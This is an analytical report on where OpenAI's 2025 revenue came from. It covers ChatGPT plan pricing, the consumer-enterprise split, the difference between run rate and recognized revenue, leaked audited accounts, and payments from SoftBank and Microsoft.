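# Where OpenAI's 2025 revenue came from: ChatGPT subscriptions, enterprise and the API

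## What OpenAI sold in 2025 and how its revenue is counted

OpenAI is an artificial-intelligence company in San Francisco that began as a nonprofit in 2015 and makes the chatbot ChatGPT. A public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, holds its business. The corporation's owners include employees, investors, Microsoft and a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI put Microsoft's stake at roughly 27% after a restructuring in October 2025.

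OpenAI has not published a full breakdown of its 2025 revenue, but its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, describes its sources in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026): subscriptions for individuals, workplace subscriptions with some usage charges on top, and a platform business in which developers and companies pay for OpenAI's models as they use them. Her account leaves out revenue from Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers and paid OpenAI part of the proceeds.

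| Product | Who pays | Basis of the charge | List price in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Go | Individuals, outside the US | Month | 399 rupees in India, from 19 August |
| ChatGPT Plus | Individuals | Month | $20 |
| ChatGPT Pro | Individuals | Month | $200 |
| ChatGPT Business ("Team" until 29 August) | Employers | Seat, per month | $30, or $25 with annual billing |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Larger employers, universities | Seat, on contract | Negotiated |
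| API | Developers and companies | Token | Varied by model |
| Models resold by Microsoft | Microsoft | Share of Microsoft's sales | 20%, according to press reports |

### Consumer plans

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. Until late summer 2025, most of those who did pay had a choice of two plans, Plus and Pro. Plus cost $20 a month all year. Pro, which cost $200 a month, launched in December 2024 and was meant for researchers, engineers and other people who rely on the most capable models every day, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro*.

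OpenAI later added a cheap plan, Go, which launched in India in August 2025 at 399 rupees a month, a little under $5 (NDTV, *OpenAI Launches New 'ChatGPT Go' Plan In India, Check Prices, Features*, 2025). It then spread to 170 more countries but reached the United States, at $8 a month, only on 16 January 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide*, 2026), so American users added nothing to Go's 2025 revenue. Many Indian users also added nothing, at least toward the end of the year, because anyone in India who enrolled from 4 November 2025 got twelve months free (ICAI, India's institute of chartered accountants, *OpenAI Launches One-Year Free Access to ChatGPT Go for Indian Users*).

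The number of subscribers is therefore a poor guide to revenue. Ten people on Pro bring in as much as a hundred on Plus, or more than four hundred on Go at the Indian price. Estimating consumer revenue requires knowing how many subscribers were on each plan and, for the last two months of 2025, roughly how many Go users were on the free year.

OpenAI's 2025 revenue figures include no advertising. In mid-January 2026 the company was still planning to test ads. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the start of the tests on 9 February, for adults in the US on the free and Go tiers. Friar also mentions commerce, meaning purchases that start inside ChatGPT, as a recent addition, but gives no figure for it.

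### Workplace seats

A seat is a ChatGPT account that an organisation pays for and one person uses. Smaller employers could buy seats online through the Team plan, which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Team* priced at $30 per user per month, or $25 with annual billing. OpenAI renamed the plan Business on 29 August 2025, and its *ChatGPT Business Rename FAQ* said prices and features would stay the same. Figures for "Team" and "Business" seats in 2025 therefore refer to the same product.

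Larger organisations bought Enterprise, and universities bought Edu. OpenAI's *ChatGPT pricing* describes Enterprise as a per-user plan on annual terms, but the price depends on what the customer negotiates. Revenue is therefore hard to estimate by multiplying seats by price, since the biggest customers' prices are unknown. Business and Enterprise customers can also buy credits for use beyond their plan's limits, which is presumably what Friar means by usage-based pricing in the workplace products.

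OpenAI has changed some of its prices since 2025, so its current price lists are not a reliable guide to that year. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business general FAQ* now lists a standard seat at $25 with monthly billing and $20 with annual billing, both $5 less than in 2025. Pro has also changed, and OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* now lists versions at $100, $200 and $500.

### The API

Developers and companies use the API (application programming interface) to run OpenAI's models inside their own software. A bank that builds a customer-service assistant on an OpenAI model pays OpenAI to use the API.

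OpenAI charges for this use by the token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Each model has one price for the tokens a customer sends and a higher price for the tokens the model produces. GPT-5, OpenAI's main release of August 2025, launched at $1.25 per million tokens sent and $10 per million produced. A customer who sent it a million tokens, about 750,000 words, and got 100,000 tokens back would pay $2.25.

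A Business seat costs the same however much it is used, while an API bill depends on both usage and the price per token. API prices were falling quickly, which FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025), a forecast FutureSearch has since replaced, described as one of the API's main weaknesses as a business. If a customer uses twice as many tokens at half the price, OpenAI earns the same amount, so token counts alone cannot establish API revenue.

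OpenAI sells ChatGPT seats and API usage separately. Its *ChatGPT Business overview* states that a Business subscription does not include API usage.

### Income through Microsoft

In 2025 a company could get the same OpenAI model directly from OpenAI or through Azure OpenAI Service on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. In January, Microsoft (2025) said that the two companies had agreements to share revenue in both directions, but it gave no rates.

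In *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, Ed Zitron, a technology writer and persistent critic of OpenAI's finances, quotes a report by The Verge that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue from ChatGPT and the API, while Microsoft pays OpenAI 20% of its revenue from the Azure service. Zitron thinks Microsoft also shares some revenue from its search engine, Bing. Microsoft's payments continued throughout 2025, and OpenAI (2026) did not announce that they would end until April 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) described them as a share of revenue from the OpenAI products that Microsoft resells on its cloud.

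OpenAI's revenue from a sale depends heavily on whether the customer buys from OpenAI or Microsoft. If a company spends $1,000 on a model directly with OpenAI, OpenAI takes in $1,000 and owes Microsoft $200. If the company spends the same amount through Azure, Microsoft takes in the $1,000 and owes OpenAI $200. OpenAI would then report five times as much revenue from the direct sale, provided that it records only its share of an Azure sale (net booking) and not the customer's whole payment (gross booking). Muppidi and Holmes, two technology reporters, found that over three years businesses bought more access to the models from OpenAI than from Microsoft.

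### Two ways of dividing the total

People who ask where OpenAI's money comes from may be asking either of two questions, and the answers do not match.

OpenAI's revenue can be divided by product, into ChatGPT and the API, or by customer, into consumers and enterprise. Readers of The Information, a technology news outlet, wanted the product split when it took up their questions about OpenAI's revenue in 2024. In the customer split, "enterprise" appears to mean all revenue from organisations, including API revenue, so it is much broader than the ChatGPT Enterprise plan.

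The category for a company's ChatGPT seats depends on whether revenue is divided by product or by customer. Suppose a design firm pays OpenAI $1,200 a month for 40 ChatGPT Business seats at $30 each, and another $500 for a tool it runs on the API. If revenue is divided by product, the $1,200 counts as ChatGPT revenue, along with a student's $20 for Plus, and only the $500 is API revenue. If it is divided by customer, the firm's whole $1,700 is enterprise revenue and the student's $20 is consumer revenue.

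So a large ChatGPT share and a large enterprise share can both be true. Imagine that consumer plans bring in 65% of a year's revenue, workplace seats 15% and the API 20%. One newspaper can then report that ChatGPT accounts for 80% of sales and another that enterprise accounts for 35%. Those figures add up to 115% because both count the seats. The overlap is useful, too, as it gives two routes to a number that OpenAI does not publish:

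workplace seats = ChatGPT share − consumer share = enterprise share − API share

The subtraction works only if both shares cover the same period, use the same total and put income from Microsoft in the same category. Combining shares from different months, or a share of a monthly run rate with a share of full-year revenue, can give a meaningless result.

Even careful analysts confuse consumer revenue with subscription revenue. FutureSearch's forecast first attributes 85% of OpenAI's annualized revenue to consumer subscriptions, but later attributes the same 85% to all subscriptions, including Team and Enterprise, and the other 15% to the API. Only the second description fits FutureSearch's figures, which put the API at $510 million a year in June 2024, about 15% of a total of $3.4 billion. The consumer share must therefore have been below 85%, with Team and Enterprise subscriptions making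 up the difference.

Estimates of API revenue also differed. The Information put it at an annualized $1 billion as early as March 2024, which would be closer to 30% of that $3.4 billion. Clear categories show that this disagreement is about the API rather than how seats were classified, but they don't settle it.

Plus and Pro count as consumer plans because individuals buy them, but many do so for their jobs. OpenAI describes Plus as a plan for "work that requires deeper reasoning", and it includes Codex, the company's coding agent. A freelance programmer who uses Codex all day on a Plus account counts as a consumer in these figures. The customer split is based on the type of plan bought, so it probably understates how much of OpenAI's revenue comes from people who use its products for work.

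### Annualized and recognized revenue

Published figures for OpenAI's revenue use two measures, annualized revenue and recognized revenue. Annualized revenue, also known as run rate or ARR, is the revenue from a recent short period, usually a month, scaled up to a full year. Recognized revenue is what a company records in its accounts for a period as it delivers the service.

A growing company's annualized revenue, or run rate, can differ greatly from its revenue for the year. If a firm sells $10 million in January and its monthly sales rise by $2 million each month, it sells $32 million in December. Multiplying that by twelve gives a run rate of $384 million, which is 52% higher than the year's actual revenue of $252 million, even with no misreporting. The January run rate, $120 million, is less than half of the year's revenue.

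The gap between run rate and revenue depends on how fast sales grow. There is no gap if sales are flat. A firm whose sales rise by 10% every month ends the year with a run rate about 60% above its revenue. OpenAI was close to that in 2024. FutureSearch estimated its December run rate at about $6 billion, against $3.7 billion in revenue for the year. The corresponding figures for 2025 are a run rate of more than $20 billion and recorded revenue of $13.07 billion, roughly the same proportion as in the example of the firm that adds $2 million a month.

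When products grow at different rates, a year-end run rate distorts each product's share of revenue as well as the total. Suppose one product sells a steady $10 million a month while another grows by $1 million a month, from $1 million in January to $12 million in December. The growing product makes up 55% of the December run rate but only 39% of the year's revenue. If the API or workplace seats grew faster than consumer plans during 2025, their share of the year-end run rate would be larger than their share of the year's revenue.

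Recognized revenue also differs from cash. An employer that bought a Business seat with annual billing on 1 October 2025 owed $300 for the year. OpenAI would recognize $25 each month as it provided the service, so $75 would count as 2025 revenue and $225 as 2026 revenue.

OpenAI's method for annualizing revenue is only partly known. The Decoder's *OpenAI hits $10 Billion in annual revenue* reported in June 2025, citing a company spokesperson, that OpenAI multiplies its current monthly revenue by twelve. This is the ordinary method, and the Financial Times had described an earlier OpenAI run rate in the same way. Zitron complains that the company has never explained its method and points out that a firm could in principle pick any good stretch of 28 or 30 days. That slightly overstates the uncertainty, though it remains unclear whether "monthly" always means a calendar month.

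### What the annualized figure leaves out

The best statement of what OpenAI counts also dates from June 2025, when the company told CNBC that it had reached $10 billion in annual recurring revenue. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the statement in *OpenAI hits $10 billion in annual recurring revenue fueled by ChatGPT growth*. The figure includes consumer products, ChatGPT business products and the API, but excludes "licensing revenue from Microsoft and large one-time deals". Daily Sabah's *OpenAI says its annualized revenue hits $10 billion* reports the same two exclusions, with a spokesperson's confirmation, and puts annualized revenue in December 2024 at about $5.5 billion.

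The Decoder says OpenAI's recurring revenue figure excludes "custom contracts", while CNBC says it excludes large one-time deals. Read literally, The Decoder's wording could exclude every Enterprise customer with a negotiated price. CNBC's wording is the safer guide because it explicitly includes the business products and excludes only deals that do not repeat. The figure also includes API revenue. Software companies often reserve "recurring revenue" for subscriptions under contract, but API customers can stop spending whenever they like, so OpenAI's figure is closer to a plain run rate than its name suggests.

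OpenAI's audited revenue may include money that its June definition of annualized revenue excludes. Zitron's later article on the audited results, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, lists 2025 payments to OpenAI of $303 million from Microsoft and $867 million from SoftBank, the Japanese group that is one of its largest investors. *OpenAI, adding it up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, lists the money that moves between OpenAI and its largest shareholders as one of three things on which the headline results depend. Zitron does not say whether the $13.07 billion of revenue includes the Microsoft and SoftBank payments. If it does, the year's total contains Microsoft money that the June definition excludes. It is less clear whether that definition also excludes SoftBank's payments, because OpenAI has not said whether it regards them as a one-time deal or as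 ordinary sales. Friar, who gave the year-end figure of more than $20 billion, does not say whether the June 2025 exclusions still applied to it.

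## What OpenAI's executives said about the total and the mix

Friar published the year-end figure on 18 January 2026, in the post that describes how OpenAI makes its money. She gives annualized revenue and computing capacity for three years, with capacity in gigawatts, a unit of electrical power that the industry uses to describe the size of data centres. The last column of this table divides revenue by capacity.

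| Year | Annualized revenue | Computing capacity | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2 billion | 0.2 GW | $10 billion |
| 2024 | $6 billion | 0.6 GW | $10 billion |
| 2025 | More than $20 billion | About 1.9 GW | About $10.5 billion |

OpenAI's 2025 capacity would be more than a quarter of the roughly 7 gigawatts that Friar thought the island of Ireland used. She gave that figure at a conference in London in March 2025, according to the transcript in Goldman Sachs' *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar on the race to build artificial general intelligence* (2025).

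Friar's post is good evidence about the total at the end of 2025. She names OpenAI's revenue streams but gives no share for any of them, so the post doesn't show the mix. She also mentions record numbers of weekly and daily users, without giving figures.

### Revenue and computing capacity

Friar writes that OpenAI's ability to serve customers, as measured by revenue, "directly tracks available compute", and that more compute would have brought in customers and money faster. If she is right, a shortage of compute held down OpenAI's revenue in 2025 and may have affected which products it came from.

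Capacity and annualized revenue both tripled in 2024, and in 2025 capacity grew 3.2-fold while annualized revenue grew at least 3.3-fold. But this comparison rests on only two yearly growth rates, and anything else at OpenAI that roughly tripled each year would match revenue just as well. Recorded revenue matches capacity a little less closely, since it grew about 3.5-fold in 2025, from an estimated $3.7 billion to $13.07 billion.

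The comparison also begins just as OpenAI's growth slowed. Epoch AI (2025), a research group that collects data on AI companies, estimated that OpenAI's annualized revenue grew 13.8 times a year from March to December 2023, and 3.2 times a year from then until August 2025. Friar gives no capacity figure for 2022, so readers can't tell from her post whether compute grew at about the same rate as revenue during the fast period. Data from that period would test her claim much more strictly than two years in which both quantities tripled.

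The figures also don't show whether compute drives revenue or revenue drives compute. Compute can plainly limit revenue. Friar said in London that OpenAI had its video generator, Sora, ready by about February or March 2024 but held it back until almost December for lack of compute. PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar Says AI Boom ‘Just Getting Started’* (2025) reported that she was still describing a constant shortage in August 2025. She had a reason to stress the problem, since she was raising money to buy more compute, and in London she introduced the Sora story as part of her investor pitch. Still, the Sora delay is a specific case in which a lack of compute kept a product from earning money.

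But revenue also pays for compute. Friar's post describes a loop in which adoption brings in revenue and revenue funds the next round of computing. A better model could raise both revenue and compute, by attracting customers and by persuading investors to pay for data centres. Friar also concedes that capacity is sometimes ahead of usage and sometimes behind it, so it is hard to see how revenue could directly track compute over periods much shorter than a year.

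The steady $10 billion per gigawatt is also hard to interpret because Friar does not separate the capacity that serves customers from the capacity that trains new models, and training brings in no revenue at the time. Fortune (2025), citing The Information, reported that OpenAI improved its "compute margin" during 2025, which is the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users. If revenue per gigawatt hardly changed despite that improvement, OpenAI may have been putting more of its capacity into research and free users. The ratio can't be used to estimate a product's revenue from the compute it uses.

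The shortage probably had at least one small effect on the mix. Friar said in London that OpenAI had at first offered Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, only on the $200 Pro plan because it lacked the compute to include it in its business plans. One investor told her he had bought Pro to get it. He wanted the tool for work, but his $200 a month would count as consumer revenue. OpenAI had extended Deep Research to Enterprise by early March 2025, so the effect on the year's totals was presumably minor.

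### The run rate through 2025

Executives' statements and Epoch AI's data give several figures for OpenAI's annualized revenue as it grew from $6 billion to $20 billion. Dividing each figure by twelve gives the monthly revenue it was based on.

| Month | Annualized revenue | Monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $5.5 billion or $6 billion | $460 million or $500 million |
| June 2025 | $10 billion | $830 million |
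| July 2025 | $12 billion | $1 billion |
| August 2025 | $13 billion | $1.08 billion |
| December 2025 | More than $20 billion | More than $1.67 billion |

The annualized figure in the July row is the monthly figure multiplied by twelve. Friar told CNBC on 20 August that OpenAI had taken in $1 billion in a month for the first time in July. The August figure comes from Epoch AI, which compiles its series from executives' statements, press releases and news reports. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI would pass $20 billion by the end of the year if it kept growing at the same rate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same forecast in a post on X in November, and Friar's January post confirmed it.

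OpenAI put its 2024 run rate at around $5.5 billion in June 2025, according to the CNBC report that Willison quotes, and Friar put it at $6 billion seven months later. She may have rounded up, or she may have included something that the June figure left out, such as licensing revenue from Microsoft. The difference matters little for the total, as the run rate grew at least 3.6-fold in 2025 from the lower figure and at least 3.3-fold from the higher one.

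OpenAI (2026), announcing a $122 billion funding round on 31 March, wrote that it was "generating $1B per quarter" by the end of 2024. This third description of late 2024 fits neither of the others. A $6 billion run rate means revenue of $500 million in December, which would leave only $500 million for October and November together, so revenue would have had to double in a single month. The figure makes more sense as a quarterly average for 2024, since $3.7 billion divided by four is a little over $900 million.

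As a rough check against the accounts, a smooth curve through the milestones gives about $12 billion of revenue for 2025, roughly $1 billion less than the $13.07 billion OpenAI recorded. Faster growth in the autumn could explain the gap only if the December run rate was around $25 billion. That seems too high, because OpenAI's March 2026 announcement put revenue at $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. More likely, the accounts include income that the run rate leaves out. The payments from Microsoft and SoftBank that Zitron lists total $1.17 billion, which is close to the size of the gap. The milestones are round numbers, though, so the match is only suggestive.

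### Consumer and enterprise shares

None of these announcements breaks down total revenue by source. The official evidence on the breakdown is a handful of statements that Friar, other executives and the company made over two years.

| Date | Speaker and occasion | What they said about the mix |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2024 | Friar, on Bloomberg TV in Las Vegas | Roughly 75% from consumer subscriptions |
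| September 2025 | An OpenAI executive, presumably Friar, at a Goldman Sachs conference | Roughly 70% consumer, 30% enterprise |
| 31 March 2026 | OpenAI, in its funding announcement | Enterprise "more than 40%" |
| 8 April 2026 | Denise Dresser, chief revenue officer, in a note on OpenAI's website | Enterprise "more than 40%" |
| 14 August 2026 | Friar, to shareholders | 60-40 at the start of 2026, with enterprise now the larger |
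| 4 November 2026 | Greg Brockman, president, in public remarks | Enterprise more than half |

In the first of these, which Bloomberg (2024) reported from the Money20/20 conference, Friar spoke of "consumer subscriptions" and called the enterprise businesses young. She did not break down the remaining quarter of revenue, which must have included workplace seats and the API, and perhaps Microsoft's payments. If she counted Microsoft separately, that quarter is an upper limit on enterprise revenue.

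The September 2025 figure is the only one from 2025, and it comes second-hand from Briefly's *Top OpenAI exec dishes at a Goldman Sachs conference* (2025), a digest of a Business Insider article. The digest does not name the executive, but Friar was at the conference. She told a reporter there that OpenAI's 2025 revenue would be about $13 billion, up from about $4 billion, according to Yahoo Finance's *OpenAI CFO* (2025). Briefly gives the same $13 billion but describes it as four times the 2024 figure, where Friar said "over 3X". That multiple was rounded up generously, so the 70/30 split may be imprecise too.

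The period that the 70/30 split covered is also unclear. The executive gave it with a forecast for the full year, so it may describe the mix OpenAI expected for all of 2025, but it may equally describe the mix in August or September. The two would differ if enterprise revenue was growing faster than consumer revenue.

The two statements from spring 2026 count as one piece of evidence because Dresser (2026), in *The next phase of enterprise AI*, repeated the funding announcement almost word for word, including its forecast that enterprise would reach parity with consumer by the end of the year. "More than 40%" is also only a lower limit. On its own, it is consistent with an enterprise share of 41% or 48% in March, and it does not show what the share was in December.

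In August, Friar told shareholders that enterprise revenue had overtaken consumer revenue and that "we entered the year at 60-40", according to a person at the meeting quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. The 60 must be the consumer share, because she then said enterprise had grown faster than the company expected. *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, Fortune, 2026) attributes the news of the crossover to a CNBC report from the same day.

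The Next Web's headline mixes up customer groups and products. Enterprise revenue appears to include ChatGPT seats, so it overtook revenue from consumers, not total ChatGPT revenue.

OpenAI's $40 billion run rate in August 2026 was about triple the $13 billion of August 2025. The Next Web mistakenly describes it as roughly double the level of a year earlier, while PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) correctly makes the comparison with the end of 2025. A reader who relied on The Next Web's comparison would put the run rate at $20 billion in the middle of 2025 and badly overestimate the year's revenue.

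Brockman's statement in November confirms that the change lasted. *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, describes a difficult first half of 2026 for OpenAI, when it trailed its rival Anthropic in sales to businesses, and a much stronger third quarter. Most of the shift to enterprise therefore seems to have happened well after the end of 2025, so the crossover should not affect estimates for that year.

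### The split at the end of 2025

The 60-40 remark is the best official evidence for the end of 2025, mainly because it is the only one that refers to that time; the September figure is almost four months too early and the March figure three months too late. Friar, the executive responsible for the accounts, also made the remark to shareholders. By then, OpenAI had filed confidentially with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for a stock market listing, so she had good reason to avoid a figure that the eventual prospectus would contradict.

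It fits the other statements, too, although not perfectly. Applying the official shares to the run rates nearest in time gives the following picture:

| Date | Run rate | Enterprise share | Enterprise run rate | Consumer run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | About $13 billion | 30% | $3.9 billion | $9.1 billion |
| End of 2025 | $20 billion | 40% | $8 billion | $12 billion |
| March 2026 | $24 billion | 40% | $9.6 billion | $14.4 billion |

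On these numbers, enterprise revenue doubled in about four months and then grew by only 20% in the next three. That is possible, but rounding could explain much of the apparent slowdown. If the true enterprise shares were 33%, 37% and 43%, an executive could reasonably describe them as "roughly 30%", "40" and "more than 40%", and enterprise revenue would have grown by about 70% and then 40%. The official statements are therefore compatible with an enterprise share in the high thirties at the end of 2025, and the 40% figure is best read as approximate.

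Friar's phrase "entered the year" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to revenue for December or for the whole fourth quarter. If the enterprise share was rising by two or three percentage points a month, as the step from 30% to 40% would imply, the two readings would give shares a few points apart.

OpenAI did not begin testing advertisements until February 2026, so the 60% from consumers must have come almost entirely from subscriptions. That was no longer true by August, when advertising was approaching a run rate of $1 billion, according to The Next Web. OpenAI was counting on this new income. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026) reported that Friar had defended the ads at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January as part of a "strong business model". If advertising counts as consumer revenue, enterprise overtook consumer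 subscriptions by a wider margin than it overtook total consumer revenue.

It is fairly certain that enterprise's share of revenue for all of 2025 was below its 40% share at the end of December, because every official statement shows enterprise gaining share. If its share rose steadily from 25% in late October 2024 to 30% in early September 2025, and then to 40% at the end of December, weighting each month by its revenue, along the curve used above, gives enterprise about 31% of 2025 revenue and consumers about 69%. Applying the year-end 60-40 split to the $13.07 billion in the accounts would give enterprise $5.2 billion, over $1 billion more than this estimate. The estimate is crude, and it assumes that all revenue outside consumer subscriptions in October 2024 came from enterprise.

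Friar gave no dollar amounts for either side of the split, and OpenAI has not published a definition of "enterprise" or "consumer". Microsoft's payments for the models it resells could fall under enterprise or outside the split. If the split covers only what OpenAI includes in its run rate, and the June 2025 exclusions still applied, those payments are in neither the 60% nor the 40%.

The largest gap in the executives' statements is the API's share of revenue at the end of 2025, which none of them has given. A 40% enterprise share could be 30% API and 10% workplace seats, or the reverse, and those would be very different businesses. The closest available information is Altman's January 2026 statement about how fast API revenue was growing.

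## What the leaked audited accounts show

OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion, according to the leaked audited accounts, which are the firmest evidence of the total. Before the leak, OpenAI's executives had given only a forecast of about $13 billion. The accounts also show that SoftBank and Microsoft paid OpenAI, but the figures that have become public don't divide revenue by product.

### How the figures became public

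On 15 June 2026, Zitron published figures from OpenAI's audited financial statements for 2024 and 2025. He had shared the documents with the Financial Times, which verified them independently, according to the blog post *Credit Where Credit Is Due*. The statements show revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025. Costs in 2025 were $34 billion, leaving an operating loss of $20.92 billion. OpenAI declined to comment, Tolomia reported in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (2026).

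Reuters, The Next Web and several other outlets repeated the figures and credited only the Financial Times. Their stories all go back to the same documents, so they don't separately confirm the figures.

OpenAI hasn't confirmed the figures, so some caution is reasonable. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, reserved judgment until the company's own filing appears. Still, the revenue figures fit information published months before the leak. In autumn 2025 The Information reported, based on disclosures to shareholders, that OpenAI had taken in about $4.3 billion in the first half of the year. According to a Reuters summary in the Cyprus Mail, this was roughly 16% more than in all of 2024. Dividing $4.3 billion by 1.16 gives $3.7 billion, which matches the audited figure for 2024.

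The same summary gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue target as $13 billion, which the company beat by about half a percent. Tolomia, citing The Next Web, writes that revenue beat an internal target of $10 billion. That may have been an earlier target, but it was out of date by the autumn. In November 2025 Altman was predicting "well more" than $13 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Trillion-Dollar Questions Bubble to the Top for OpenAI*, but revenue only slightly exceeded that figure.

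Zitron had argued that $13 billion was too high, so he was unlikely to promote an inflated figure. In April 2026 he wrote that OpenAI would have needed to make $8 billion in one quarter to reach that total. He estimated first-half revenue at $2.27 billion from leaked Azure data.

That estimate is very hard to reconcile with the audited total. If OpenAI had taken in only $2.27 billion by the end of June, it would have needed $10.8 billion in the second half, or an average of $1.8 billion a month. That average is higher than even the year-end run rate Friar announced, which works out at a little under $1.7 billion a month, and she said revenue first reached $1 billion a month in July. If first-half revenue was $4.3 billion, OpenAI needed about $1.46 billion a month, which is plausible for a company growing that fast. *Credit Where Credit Is Due* likewise concludes that Zitron's scoop undermined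 his earlier claims about inflated sales.

### From a $20 billion run rate to $13.07 billion

OpenAI's claim of $20 billion in annualized revenue describes only its pace in December, so growth alone is enough to explain why it is higher than the $13.07 billion for the full year. Gizmodo suggested that the difference came from "funky business math".

The revenue to expect from these figures depends on how the run rate got from $6 billion at the start of the year to $20 billion at the end. If it rose in a straight line, its average over the year was halfway between the two, and revenue would have been $13 billion. If it grew by the same percentage every month, it spent more of the year at the lower levels, and the average was lower too:

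(20 − 6) ÷ ln(20 ÷ 6) = 14 ÷ 1.204 = $11.6 billion

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. The first-half figure makes it possible to test both paths in more detail.

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | Full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same percentage growth each month | $4.1 billion | $7.5 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Straight-line growth | $4.75 billion | $8.25 billion | $13 billion |
| Reported revenue | $4.3 billion | $8.8 billion | $13.07 billion |

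The reported figure for the second half is the audited total minus the unaudited $4.3 billion that OpenAI disclosed to shareholders for the first half. It would be wrong if the two numbers were based on different accounting methods.

The straight-line estimate comes very close to the audited total only because its two errors cancel out. It is almost $500 million too high for the first half and about $500 million too low for the second. It also puts the run rate at $13 billion at the end of June, although OpenAI had just announced $10 billion. The percentage-growth estimate fits the first half much better. Its shortfall is mainly in the second half, where it is about $1.3 billion too low.

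Part of that shortfall comes from the dates assigned to the two annualized revenue figures. The formula places $6 billion on 1 January and $20 billion on 31 December. If each figure is one December's revenue multiplied by twelve, it reflects the rate around the middle of that month. Adding up twelve monthly figures on that basis gives $12.2 billion for the year, with $4.3 billion in the first half and $7.9 billion in the second. The first half then matches the reported figure, and the second is about $0.9 billion short. Starting from the $5.5 billion that OpenAI gave for December 2024, rather than Friar's later $6 billion, would lower the year's total by $0.4 billion.

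OpenAI's 2025 revenue was higher than its run rates implied, the opposite of what Gizmodo suggested. Most or all of the excess seems to have come after June.

### Where the extra revenue could have come from

December revenue may have been well above $1.67 billion, the monthly equivalent of a $20 billion run rate. Friar said the run rate was "more than" $20 billion but gave no upper limit. The Financial Times reported that monthly revenue was nearly $2 billion by the end of 2025, a figure TechSpot repeats. Taken literally, that would mean a run rate of almost $24 billion.

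Revenue in early 2026 points to a lower figure for December. Sacra's *OpenAI*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, gives $5.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion for the second. The first figure fits the headline of The Information's *OpenAI Generated Nearly $6 Billion in Revenue in First Quarter*. It averages $1.9 billion a month, which leaves little room for growth if December revenue was already nearly $2 billion. Between the two quarters, revenue grew by about 5.5% a month. Projecting that growth backward from February gives about $1.7 billion for December, or an annual run rate of $20.5 billion.

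Revenue may have grown more slowly over the winter than in the spring, in which case December's revenue was higher than this projection. A figure between $1.7 billion and $1.9 billion seems most likely, and "nearly $2 billion" could loosely describe the upper part of that range.

Even at the top of the range, the announced run rates imply second-half revenue about half a billion dollars below the reported $8.8 billion. They give about $1 billion for July and $1.08 billion for August. Steady percentage growth from August to $1.67 billion in December would produce $7.8 billion for the second half, and growth to $1.9 billion would produce $8.3 billion.

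Income outside the run rate could account for the rest if OpenAI was still excluding Microsoft's licensing payments and large one-time deals. Microsoft's $303 million is too small to fill the gap, particularly as some of it presumably came in the first half. SoftBank's $867 million could fill it, but only if OpenAI treated it as a one-time deal and recorded much of it after June, and neither is known. The run rates are also rounded, and an error of a few percent in each of six months could add up to a few hundred million dollars.

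How OpenAI counts sales through partners is a less promising explanation. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, found that a widely reported run rate of $70 billion for September 2026 counted customers' full payments to partners, so that investors could compare OpenAI with Anthropic. Under OpenAI's own accounting, which records only its share of certain partner sales, the run rate was $50 billion. Using the broader method in 2025 would have made OpenAI's run rates too high for the audited revenue, but they were too low.

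### SoftBank and Microsoft

SoftBank and Microsoft are the only payers that Zitron names. SoftBank paid OpenAI $867 million in 2025, or 6.6% of the year's revenue, and Microsoft paid $303 million, or 2.3%. The other $11.9 billion, or 91%, came from customers that the published figures do not identify.

Cape Fear Advisors counts both payments as revenue and calculates that about 9% of OpenAI's 2025 total came from two of its largest investors. Its article is based on Zitron's report, not the documents themselves, and the report leaves open whether both payments were revenue. The article's interpretation is probably right, because SoftBank invested far more than $867 million in OpenAI during 2025. The payment therefore can't be the investment itself, and a purchase of OpenAI's products is the obvious alternative.

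In February 2025 SoftBank and OpenAI announced that SoftBank would spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products for use across its own group, which includes the chip designer Arm and a Japanese mobile network. They also planned a joint venture to sell OpenAI's technology to other Japanese companies. The $867 million is 29% of one year's commitment. SoftBank may have started buying well into the year or increased its purchases gradually, but the published figures don't show when it paid or what it received.

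Revenue from an investor is weaker evidence of demand than revenue from an ordinary customer. A shareholder that invests in a company and then buys its products is getting some of its own money recorded as sales. The shareholder also benefits if those sales help to raise the company's valuation, so it may buy more, or pay more, than it otherwise would. This doesn't mean that the $867 million was improper or that SoftBank's staff didn't use what it bought, but it is hard to know how much an unconnected company of the same size would have spent.

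Microsoft is also a large shareholder, but the $303 million may be mainly OpenAI's share of what Microsoft sells to its own customers. If so, the demand comes from those customers, not from Microsoft. Cape Fear Advisors' 9% would then combine two different kinds of revenue, and the 6.6% from SoftBank would be the better measure of what an investor itself spent.

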